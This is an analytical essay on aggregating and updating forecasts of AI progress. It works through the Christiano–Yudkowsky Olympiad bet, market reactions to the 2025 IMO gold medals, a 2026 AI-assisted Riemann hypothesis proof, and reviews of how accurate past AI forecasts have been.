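Economists also disagree about individuals. Fuhrer studied two surveys of professional forecasters, one of them run by the European Central Bank, and a survey of American consumers. He found that individuals significantly underreact as well. Random errors may explain part of the difference between individuals and averages in these tests. If someone enters a number carelessly and corrects it later, this shows up as overreaction in the test, but such errors mostly cancel out in an average.

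### Discounting old forecasts and asking for new ones

After a major result, an aggregator can wait for people to revise their forecasts. On a question open for 145 days, being ten points behind for five days adds only 0.0003 to the average Brier score, and being 50 points behind adds 0.009. However, people who rely on the aggregate forecast during those days see the full error, and that may be when they are most interested in the forecast.

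Another option is to discard every forecast made before the result, which removes the stale forecasts but leaves fewer to average. In the data of Hassoun and colleagues, forecasts on the same question had a standard deviation of about 18 points. If these differences are independent errors, the standard error is 1.8 points for the mean of 100 forecasts and 4.7 points for the mean of 15. In the opening example, using only the 15 new forecasts is therefore better if the news justifies a change of more than about five points. For smaller changes, it is better to keep all 100.

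The calculation assumes that the 15 are typical, which is doubtful if they chose to revise. An aggregator can deal with this by asking a random sample of forecasters for new numbers and including those who answer "no change". With 30 replies, the standard error would be 3.3 points. It would be lower if the aggregator averaged the change in each person's forecast, because long-standing disagreements between people would then cancel out.

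It helps to collect people's revised forecasts before they see each other's. Olin Business School's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019) describes a study of Estimize, a website where people forecast company earnings. The study covered 2,516 users and 2,147 earnings releases, and included experiments that randomly varied what users could see. Crowd estimates were more accurate when users could not see earlier ones, and the site began hiding them in October 2015. Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, to keep the first forecasts from influencing later ones too much. It could do the same for a day or two after a major result, when the displayed number depends on only a few early revisions.

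### Conditional forecasts

An aggregator can avoid much of the delay by asking about the result in advance. Suppose forecasters say in January that the target event has a 40% chance if a laboratory achieves the result this year and a 25% chance if it does not. If a laboratory achieves it in June, the aggregator can publish 40% at once. Forecasters don't have to revise quickly, and they have judged what the result would mean before the excitement around it could influence them.

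The answers also show how likely forecasters had thought the result was. If their overall forecast is 30%, the two conditional forecasts imply that they gave the result a one-in-three chance. If they separately put that chance at 60%, their answers are inconsistent and somebody should ask why. Some inconsistency is normal in an aggregate, because the medians for different questions can conflict even when each person's answers are consistent.

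If the overall forecast has changed for other reasons by June, it is better to reuse the likelihood ratio than the 40%. Going from 30% to 40% multiplies the odds by 1.56. If the forecast had already risen to 50% before the result, the same ratio would take it to 61%. This assumes that the other news did not change how informative the result is. For example, if a rival laboratory had already achieved the same thing, the ratio should be closer to 1.

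The main weakness of conditional forecasts is that someone has to think of the result beforehand. On Metaculus, a conditional pair must also link two existing yes-or-no questions, so the condition is usually a threshold. A forecast conditional on a score above 90% is the same whether the score is 91% or 100%, regardless of the harness or the number of attempts. Advance forecasts would be most useful for surprising results, but people have little incentive to think about them. If a condition has a 5% chance of being met, there is a 95% chance that Metaculus will annul the forecasts that assume it is met, rather than score them.

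### Adjusting the number without counting news twice

The aggregator can also change the published number itself. If it trusts a likelihood ratio of 1.56 and only 15% of the forecasters have revised, the average log-odds contain 15% of the effect. The correction is to add the rest:

adjustment = share not yet revised × log(likelihood ratio)

The adjustment here is 0.85 × 0.44, or 0.38, which moves the aggregate from 31.4% to 40%. Once 60% have revised, the adjustment should be 0.18, and after everyone has revised, it should be zero.

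An aggregator that keeps its original adjustment after forecasters update counts the news twice. If it added 8.5 points to the mean of 31.5% and never removed them, the published number would rise from 40% to 48.5% as the other 85 forecasters moved to 40%. It would also double-count the news if it applied the adjustment on top of recency weights that had already moved the median to 40%, or if it extremized after everyone had responded to the same announcement. Some forecasters may have anticipated the result or heard about it early, so a forecast's date is only a rough guide to whether it includes the news.

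If the organisers choose the likelihood ratio, the aggregate partly becomes their own forecast. They can avoid this by estimating the ratio from a random sample of members or deriving it from conditional forecasts. Publishing the adjusted and unadjusted numbers side by side would let readers judge the correction.

Readers can make the same mistake. Someone who checks the aggregate a week after the result, finds it at 40% and multiplies the odds by 1.56 to account for the result will get 51%. To avoid this, they need to know how many of the forecasts behind the 40% were made after the result.

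## Two results in mathematics: the 2025 Olympiad gold medal and the 2026 Riemann proof

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky were arguing about how suddenly AI would advance, and looked for a testable event on which they disagreed. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, where contestants attempt six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025, and that Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

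Christiano also wrote down how he would react. At the time he gave a 25% chance to transformative AI by 2040, usually defined as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. He said that a gold medal might raise this to about 40%. By conservation of expected evidence, his forecast x if no AI won gold must satisfy

0.08 × 40% + 0.92 × x = 25%

which gives x = 23.7%. Four contests without a gold medal would have lowered his forecast by 1.3 points, while a gold medal would have raised it by 15.

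Going from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, so Christiano was using a likelihood ratio of 2. His numbers imply that gold had about a 13% chance if transformative AI was coming by 2040 and about a 6% chance if it wasn't. He thought gold was unlikely either way, so even this rare event would leave him thinking transformative AI by 2040 was less likely than not.

He planned a smaller change if an AI won gold without being able to solve the hardest problems, and no change if it won bronze or silver, which he thought had about a 20% chance. The rule about silver is not quite consistent, because a silver medal at any contest but the last makes gold more likely the following year, so it should already move the forecast part of the way towards 40%.

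### One bit of credit

Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky should get "1 bit of epistemic credit" if an AI won gold. One bit represents a factor of two in probability, and Yudkowsky had thought an AI gold twice as likely as Christiano had. If no AI won, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%, a ratio of 1.1.

A gold medal would shift someone who trusted both men equally to 2:1 in Yudkowsky's favour, and no gold would shift them to 1.1:1 in Christiano's. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit of credit if he won, and invited him to name a higher probability in advance. Yudkowsky stayed at 16%. At 32%, he would have gained two bits from a gold medal but lost almost half a bit without one.

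A commenter objected that a ratio of 2:1 was far too strong and suggested about 1.05 instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the 2:1 rule to a footnote. The bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, but readers wanted to know whose general picture of AI was better. The arithmetic is correct for two fixed sources of probabilities, but the two men's probabilities could easily have been different. Christiano first thought that gold was well over five years away. Within a week he raised his estimate of its probability after looking at old problems and medal thresholds, without learning anything new about AI.

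### The price of a gold medal

Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* let anyone bet play money on the same question. One early trader sold until the price fell from 58% to 40%, and complained that the bet would tie up funds for years.

In July 2024, the price rose by 20 points around the time of a retracted article about a silver-medal performance by Google DeepMind's systems, and by 30 points around the time of the company's own announcement. Soon afterwards, one commenter gave the price as 69%. It then drifted down. In January 2025, a trader on Manifold bet against gold, saying there had been no news of AlphaProof, one of the DeepMind systems, for six months. Another replied that Google rarely releases a second version of such a system so soon. On 12 July 2025, three days before the contest's first exam, the price was 45%.

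On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. According to the announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), the model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access. The market price rose to 93%. Two days later Google announced the same score, based on marking by the Olympiad's own graders. The market resolved yes after Christiano confirmed the result.

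The last column combines these prices with Christiano's conditional forecasts to give the implied probability of transformative AI, assuming nothing else had changed. Each figure is the average of 40% and 23.7%, weighted by the chance of gold.

| Date | Chance of gold | Implied chance of transformative AI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 (Christiano) | 8% | 25% |
| July 2024, after the silver medal | 69% | 35% |
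| 12 July 2025 | 45% | 31% |
| Just before OpenAI's announcement | 26% | 28% |
| Just after it | 93% | 39% |

Someone who followed the market would have made two thirds of Christiano's update a year before the gold medal and then reversed most of it. The announcement would have raised their forecast by 11 points, or by 8 if they had ignored the fall in the final week.

That fall is hard to justify. The 26% comes from a commenter who recalled a probability of 50% a week before the announcement and attributed the drop to a lack of news. The comment doesn't name the market, but Manifold's 45% on 12 July fits the earlier figure. A drop from 50% to 26% multiplies the odds by 0.35. If traders were certain to hear nothing without a gold medal, they must have thought a gold medal had a 65% chance of becoming public by then.

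This was much too high, because the second exam had taken place only on 16 July, and DeepMind had announced its silver medal on 25 July the year before. According to an account quoted in Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), companies cooperating with the organisers had also agreed to wait until at least 28 July, though Google later got permission to announce earlier. Traders may not have known about the agreement, but they could have remembered the previous year's date. Weak results from public models, such as the 11.9% that xAI's Grok 4 scored on the new problems, may have contributed to the fall, although nobody had expected gold from the models already on sale.

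### Whether traders should have seen it coming

After the announcement, some people asked why the price hadn't been higher all along. Public models were already scoring about 30% on similar contests, and one had earned most of the marks on a single Olympiad problem. One commenter argued that a score of 30% proves a model can do the task in principle, so models should soon reach 80%.

The main reply was that a capable model could not win a medal unless somebody entered it. Nobody had reported a serious attempt. In April 2025 a trader on Manifold said the two largest uncertainties were whether top laboratories would invest in the contest and whether the organisers would choose problems that are hard for AI. If a serious attempt had a 65% chance of happening and a 70% chance of succeeding, even someone very confident in the technology should have put the chance of a medal at about 45%.

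The second uncertainty disappeared during the week of the contest. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, which go up to 50 for "brutal" problems. Five of the 2025 problems were rated 25 or lower, which had happened in only one other year since 2000. In May, Google had announced that its Deep Think system had solved a problem rated 30. So anyone who read the problems after the exams had a reason to raise their forecast while the price was falling. The reply therefore supports a price near 50% before the contest, but not 26% after it.

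Christiano's 8% differs because he gave it more than three years earlier. He later wrote that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He had made a good guess about which kinds of problems would be easy for AI, and had thought that solving those would be enough for gold in 10–20% of years. He had also given only a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the contests, and neither company's model solved problem 6 in 2025.

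Other forecasters had been more optimistic. *I bet USD500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* describes a bet made at even odds in early 2023. A commenter there put the chance at 30–35%, but only for an AI that had not trained on earlier contest problems.

Some aggregated forecasts were for questions that required more than a gold-medal score. The resolution of Polymarket's contract depended on two outside bodies, one of which, the IMO Grand Challenge, required the AI to be open source before the contest began. In the last trades "yes" shares cost a tenth of a cent, so traders were almost certain it would resolve no, although two companies had reached the gold-medal score. Metaculus' *When will an AI win a Gold Medal* also required an open-source system, and its median in October 2024 was July 2026. Traders in *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, another Manifold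 market, discussed a 40-point gap between prices for nominally the same event and attributed it to wording.

### What the medal said about AI

OpenAI's announcement raised the Manifold market's odds of gold about 38-fold, but Christiano had planned only to double his odds of transformative AI. Epoch AI argued for an even smaller change. It said the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and that failing the sixth ruled out only extremely rapid progress because the problem was so hard. The new achievement was reliability, since the models had one submission per problem and made no logical errors in the five proofs.

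The easy 2025 paper lowers the likelihood ratio. Suppose in a normal year AI had a 60% chance of gold if transformative AI was near and a 30% chance if it was not, which gives Christiano's ratio of 2. On the 2025 paper, these chances might have been 95% and 80%. The ratio would then be 1.2, and a forecast of 25% would rise to 28% instead of 40%. Christiano's advance rule also supported a smaller update, because the models had won gold without solving the hardest problem.

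Mowshowitz drew the opposite conclusion because of how the companies had achieved the result. DeepMind's 2024 entry was a specialised system that exceeded the time limit. OpenAI said it had used a general-purpose language model and new training techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to check. Mowshowitz thought the medal alone was surprising but "not that big a deal", and expected the techniques to improve reasoning on other subjects.

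The bet did not distinguish between kinds of AI system. Christiano had mainly worried that a traditional theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs in a formal language, would have a lucky year. A gold medal won by a general language model writing ordinary prose was probably stronger evidence about AI in general. Someone who had recorded a conditional forecast for "gold" would therefore have been right to adjust it on learning which kind of system had won.

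Outsiders could not fully check that information. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that the same pupils could go from missing bronze to winning gold if their team leader gave them more time, let them work together or submitted only their best attempts. He declined to comment on AI results whose methods nobody had disclosed in advance. Google had also given its model general hints on Olympiad problems and a set of good solutions to earlier ones. Such details matter when comparing two companies, but they don't undermine Mowshowitz's main point, because the models of 2022 would not have won gold even with this kind of help. AI solved much harder problems over the next sixteen months, so his reading was the better one, at least in mathematics.

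### Forecasts of a Riemann proof

When Alpöge announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky wrote that forecasters "still had Riemann at 2035 one week earlier". Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, identifies this forecast as the median on a Metaculus question about when someone would resolve the hypothesis. In July 2025, the median of 65 forecasts on the same question was April 2044, according to a list of related questions beside casens's *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* (2021).

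A forecast can have a median date years away and still give a substantial chance of an early proof. A median in late 2035 is about nine years from November 2026. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance of a proof is about 7.4% per year, because 0.926⁹ is about 0.5. The table converts other forecasts in the same way.

| Date | Source | Forecast | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Metaculus | Median April 2044 | 4% |
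| February 2026 | Small Manifold market | 25% by 2028 | 9–14% |
| June 2026 | Larger Manifold market | 42% for a proof or disproof by AI before 2035 | 6% |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | Median in the 2040s | 3–5% |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | Median 2035 | 7–8% |

The February figure comes from the market *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, which required publication in a journal and had only 16 traders. The June figure is listed on Coinrithm, a site that collects market prices. The July 2026 figure comes from Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

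A forecast based only on history would be much lower. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* estimates that notable conjectures have a half-life of about 100 years, or a 0.7% chance of being resolved each year. The November forecast was ten times as high, so forecasters had already allowed for a lot of help from AI or for other signs of progress.

The Metaculus forecasters also put more probability on an early proof than their median date suggests. In July 2025 they gave a 25% chance of a proof by June 2030, which is nearly 6% a year. If that rate was constant, they gave about an 8% chance of a proof by the day it came, which happens to be the chance Christiano had given to a gold medal.

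Terence Tao had suggested 2050 about a month before the announcement. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved in 2026, but they were more open to an early proof than this makes them seem. Navier–Stokes had been solved in September, so their forecast covered at most four months, and 10% in four months is about 27% a year. If each of the five remaining problems had a 7.4% chance of being solved per year, the chance that at least one would be solved was 32% a year. The two groups therefore roughly agreed, if the five problems were about equally hard for AI.

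Forecasts for AI working alone had even moved to later dates. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when AI will settle a Millennium problem by itself and publish in a peer-reviewed journal. Between January 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast moved from December 2033 to December 2035, and the forecast chance of success before 2030 fell from 39% to 26.5%. Time passing without a success would by itself have lowered that chance to 30%. The rest of the fall could come from a few new forecasters, since the question had only 14 in January 2025 and 17 in June 2026. The Riemann proof might not count under this question, because Alpöge guided the work.

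### From the October manuscripts to the proof

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that Claude quickly gave up and turned to a related question. Forecasters who knew this had a reason to predict a somewhat later date for a proof.

On 6 October OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, from about 4,000 problems given to the model, or roughly one group for every eleven problems. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The number of attempts makes the release more informative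 than a list of successes alone, but it doesn't show how OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems.

Two of the results were proofs of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the relevant points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line. Mathematicians already knew that these points lie less than 1/2 away from the line, but had no smaller limit that held for all of them. The new proofs reduced the limit to 3/8. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that the 3/8 limit already had most of the full hypothesis's consequences for number theory. At a dinner on 19 November, someone asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he cited the October result as a reason not to be sure.

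By then Alpöge already had the proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that he obtained it on 16 November and waited four days to announce it. His timeline of the work starts with one of OpenAI's October results. Claude's explanation in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he published only a 17-million-line version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs, according to Williams.

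The Metaculus median moved from the 2040s in July to 2035 in November, so the implied yearly chance roughly doubled. This was a modest change given Navier–Stokes and hundreds of other results, including a partial proof of the hypothesis itself. Mowshowitz notes that many forecasters had not updated their entries, and assumes they really expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. If Metaculus still uses the weights described earlier, stale forecasts can't fully explain the modest change, because the newest ten of the 65 entries carry about half the weight. Either fewer than ten people revised their forecasts after October, or many of those who did still expected a long wait.

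AI forecasts did no better. Shortly before the announcement became public, the forecaster Peter Wildeford asked Claude for an estimate for a 40-day window. Claude gave 0.05% and said anything above 0.5% would be badly miscalibrated. A median date of 2035 implies about 0.8% for 40 days, 17 times as much. In the terms of the Olympiad bet, the crowd earned four bits of credit against Claude. Claude later said its biggest mistake was not treating the question itself as evidence that somebody might already have a proof.

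At least one person, a commenter on Aaronson's blog, had done better than the crowd. He had bet a penny that someone would settle the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2027. If he gave this a 50% chance, his yearly rate was about eight times the crowd's, which would put him three bits ahead. The objection to Christiano's one bit applies even more strongly here, because people whose bold predictions had failed had no reason to post that day.

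### Who revised what

The clearest revision was on another Millennium problem, P versus NP, which asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. On the betting exchange Kalshi, the probability of a resolution before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within about a week, at least a 19-fold increase in the odds. Mowshowitz called this an overreaction but also thought 5% had been too low. If the correct probability beforehand was 15%, the news justified less than a six-fold increase in the odds, even if 50% is now correct.

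VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that proofs separating major algebraic complexity classes, a subject close to P versus NP, appeared in the same ten days as the Riemann proof. Traders who reacted to those proofs had more direct evidence than the Riemann proof provided.

The prices for different deadlines were also hard to reconcile. Traders gave a 16% chance of a verified answer in the last 37 days of 2026 and a 50% chance of one before 2028. If the daily chance were constant, the 50% would mean only a 6% chance in those 37 days. The prices therefore imply that the daily chance would fall by about two thirds in January, even though AI should be improving. One possible justification is that a laboratory might already have had an unannounced answer, as Alpöge had for four days. Mowshowitz thought the 16% was too high and the prices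 for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low.

People who discussed what the Riemann proof meant for AI in general mostly described their reactions without giving numbers. Häggström, a mathematician, wrote that the proof frightened him because it suggested how little time was left before superintelligent AI, but he didn't give a probability from before or after it. The AI Futures Project made its largest revision ten days before the proof was announced, so the proof cannot have caused it.

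### How much Riemann should change forecasts of AI

Yudkowsky's first argument for a large revision is that people had named this problem in advance. Earlier successes might have come on problems that happened to suit AI, but this one was chosen decades ago, so it can't have been selected for that reason. Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, had told Scientific American in *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve* that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis. If it happened, he said, mathematicians' jobs would be "the least of our problems".

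Naming the problem in advance prevents one kind of cherry-picking, but the likelihood ratio behind the warning can become outdated. Suppose that in 2014 someone gave an AI close to general intelligence a 50% chance of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and a more specialised AI a 1% chance. A proof would multiply their odds that AI was close to general intelligence by 50. By October 2026 the same person had seen AI solve Navier–Stokes and hundreds of other problems but still show obvious weaknesses elsewhere. They might reasonably have raised the 1% to 20%, which would reduce the ratio to 2.5.

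This reduction is only legitimate for someone who also revised their forecast when the earlier results arrived. Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, complains about people who don't. He recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved a Millennium problem. After Navier–Stokes, he saw people deny that they had ever doubted AI could do it and name a new test. Someone who dismissed Navier–Stokes in September because Riemann was the real test, then dismissed Riemann in November because Navier–Stokes had made it likely, has not updated on either result.

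Another argument for a large revision is that the skill involved resembles that needed for AI research. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work on anything with a definite test, including making AI better. Häggström notes that software engineering and cybersecurity, which also saw rapid progress in the past year, have much in common with mathematics. Computers can check answers in all three subjects, so progress in them is weak evidence about tasks without such checks. The proof should therefore move a forecast of automated AI research more than a forecast of AI matching every professional. Forecasts of economic impact should move even less. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson said he knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, although he expected some to follow once people understood the ideas.

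Sceptics have suggested that if AI proved the Riemann hypothesis sooner than expected, the problem may have been easier than expected. This is partly right. Suppose, for example, that a forecaster thinks strong and weak AI equally likely, and gives a 20% chance that the problem is only moderately hard. The chances of a proof by November 2026 are as follows.

| | Moderately hard (20%) | Very hard (80%) | Overall |
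|---|---|---|---|
| Strong AI | 60% | 20% | 28% |
| Weak AI | 30% | 1% | 6.8% |

A proof raises the probability that the problem was only moderately hard from 20% to 52%, and the probability of strong AI from 50% to 80%. If the forecaster then learns for certain that the problem was moderately hard, the probability of strong AI falls to 67%, still above the original 50%. So the proof can be evidence for both explanations, and the objection weakens the case for a large revision without removing it. Häggström quotes a reply from Nate Soares, who has long warned about advanced AI. Soares accepts the point but says that much better AI algorithms may also turn out to be easier than expected.

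The mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo has a 940-page draft of a different proof, which he wrote without AI. He says it is far from ready and has a number of problems. If he completes it, the sceptics' argument will be stronger, because the hypothesis was within reach of an individual human mathematician in 2026. Forecasters should then attribute more of the AI's success to how tractable the problem was.

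OpenAI got most of its October results from one prompt each, whereas Claude gave up on Riemann when Anthropic simply asked it to try. Alpöge then supplied the direction and worked through repeated attempts with Claude, although he says it left him far behind near the end. The proof is strong evidence of what an expert can do with AI, but weaker evidence that AI can choose and carry out research alone.

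### A partly expected result and an unexpected one

The Olympiad and Riemann results differ in how much they could justify changing another forecast. A result with probability P(E) can multiply the probability of any other claim by at most 1/P(E). The Olympiad gold had a 45% chance, so it could raise a forecast of transformative AI by a factor of at most 2.2, from 31% to 69%. The Riemann proof had only a 0.8% chance in the last 40 days of 2026, so its limit was too high to matter in practice. It could justify a large revision but didn't have to, since a rare result can still be weak evidence.

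The absence of each result would also have affected forecasts differently. On Christiano's numbers and the 12 July price, a gold medal would raise the forecast from 31% to 40%, and no medal would lower it to 24%. If a Riemann proof would also have raised a forecast from 31% to 40%, forty more days without one would have lowered it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Forecasters therefore had to account for either Olympiad outcome, but could ignore an ordinary week without a Riemann proof.

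Forecasters of general AI could mostly ignore P versus NP when the chance of a solution before 2028 was 5%, but they can't now that it is 50%. A forecaster might give AI a 60% chance of matching experts at most tasks by 2030 if P versus NP is solved before 2028, and a 40% chance if it isn't. If they accept Kalshi's price, their overall forecast should already be 50%. If they think the traders overreacted and the right chance of a solution is 20%, their forecast should be 44%.

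## How well AI forecasts have anticipated progress

The Riemann proof surprised forecasters, but one surprise can't show that they tend to underestimate AI progress. A better test is to check many forecasts against their outcomes and compare the overestimates with the underestimates. Several reviews have done this for forecasts made since 2019.

### Benchmarks and mathematics

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Several were about AI benchmarks, including MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) and QuALITY (questions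 about long texts). The table shows the probabilities forecasters gave to the results AI achieved, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

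Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it didn't beat the trend algorithm either. This suggests that forecasters neglected evidence they already had. It doesn't prove that a trend line would have predicted the AI results, because the comparison also covers subjects such as nuclear weapons.

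A survey about 2025 produced more accurate forecasts. Around the start of that year, the website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks by December, and Epoch AI reviewed the answers. The starting scores in the table include those of OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model announced while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
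| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, where 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median respondent was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-Bench Verified. Many respondents gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained it, close to the ideal 80%. But everyone was forecasting the same five scores, so the hundreds of ranges provide at most five separate tests.

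The overall median forecast for FrontierMath was close to the final score because two opposite errors offset each other. According to Epoch AI, the median before o3 was about 30% below the final score, and the median after o3 was about 10% above it. Respondents therefore moved in the right direction but about a third too far. Some of the excess may reflect a difference in testing rather than overreaction, since respondents saw OpenAI's own score for o3, about 25%, while the question used Epoch AI's tests, which put o3 nearer 19%.

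Other forecasters were much further off on the same benchmark. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He had been more optimistic than most of the panel but less optimistic than the AI Digest survey's median respondent, who had expected 40% by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, he forecast 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

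The largest forecasting errors were about mathematical research. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium problem was about 2054. Todd gave a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. OpenAI's solution of Navier–Stokes came 15 months before that date.

### Revenue and other effects

Revenue also grew faster than people expected. The median forecast in the AI Digest survey was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would together be earning $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the correct figure for December 2024 at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the supplied figure, while actual revenue rose to 4.8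 times the correct one. Measured as ratios, the outdated starting figure and the underestimate of growth therefore contributed about equally to the error.

Superforecasters made a similar mistake for 2026. Todd reports that they expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of the year, but that the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Other forecasts were too high. The AI Digest survey's median respondent expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but the figure was about 0.6%. Participants in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that technology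 always moves faster than forecasters expect would have made them worse.

Errors can also differ between measures of AI itself. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) found no overall bias across 69 resolved questions from a set commissioned in 2019. Metaculus had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Prieto notes that some of those measures have little to do with AI progress. For example, the supercomputers in one set of questions mostly run scientific simulations. Still, someone who looked at only one group of questions could have concluded that Metaculus was too cautious about AI, or the opposite, depending on the group.

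### A scenario that ran ahead of events

The AI Futures Project made the opposite error, overestimating how fast AI would progress in 2025. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described how AI might develop from mid-2025 until the end of 2027, with numbers for benchmark scores, revenue and computing power. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025, they found that these measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario had the best score on SWE-Bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

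The overall figure depends on how one averages. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% by averaging over categories of prediction, the method they prefer. When they used individual predictions instead, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. By July 2026, with more data, their preliminary estimate was 75%. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70–90%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events of 2027, its most dramatic year, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, they would run from about August 2027 to December 2028. The rise from 65% to 75% suggests that the gap between actual progress and the scenario had nearly stopped growing. If both figures are averages since the scenario's publication in April 2025, progress in the first half of 2026 must have run at about 90% of the scenario's pace. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, if METR was right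 about Anthropic, AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. They therefore thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive after 2027, and the scenario was never their central forecast. Progress below 100% of the scenario's pace shows that the scenario was too fast, but is weaker evidence that their probabilities were wrong.

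Even so, several forecasters took 2025 as a reason to expect slower progress. Greenblatt lowered the chance of AGI before 2029 after GPT-5, and the AI Futures Project's medians also moved later. Opinion then turned, and FutureSearch, the most conservative contributor to the scenario's original timeline forecast, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed close to reality and began revising its own dates.

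The forecasting group Sentinel made one of the largest revisions, moving its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028 (Croxton 2026, *'I was seriously wrong'*). Measured from November 2026 to the middle of each year, the remaining wait fell from 4.6 years to 1.6. Doubling the expected pace of progress would bring the date only to early 2029, so a forecaster who had expected steady progress would need another reason to say 2028, such as a belief that progress will keep accelerating.

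### One misjudgement behind many misses

The four probabilities that superforecasters gave in the 2022 tournament multiply to about 1 in 32,000, but that figure overstates the evidence of bad forecasting because the results were not independent. A model that is good at hard mathematics problems is usually also good at exams and long texts, and Epoch AI notes that scores are strongly correlated even between benchmarks as different as FrontierMath and OSWorld.

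Suppose a forecaster gives fast progress a 10% chance and slow progress 90%. Each of four striking results has a 55% chance if progress is fast and a 5% chance if it is slow, so each has a 10% chance overall. The four results are independent once the pace is known. The chance that all four happen is then

0.1 × 0.55⁴ + 0.9 × 0.05⁴ = 0.9%

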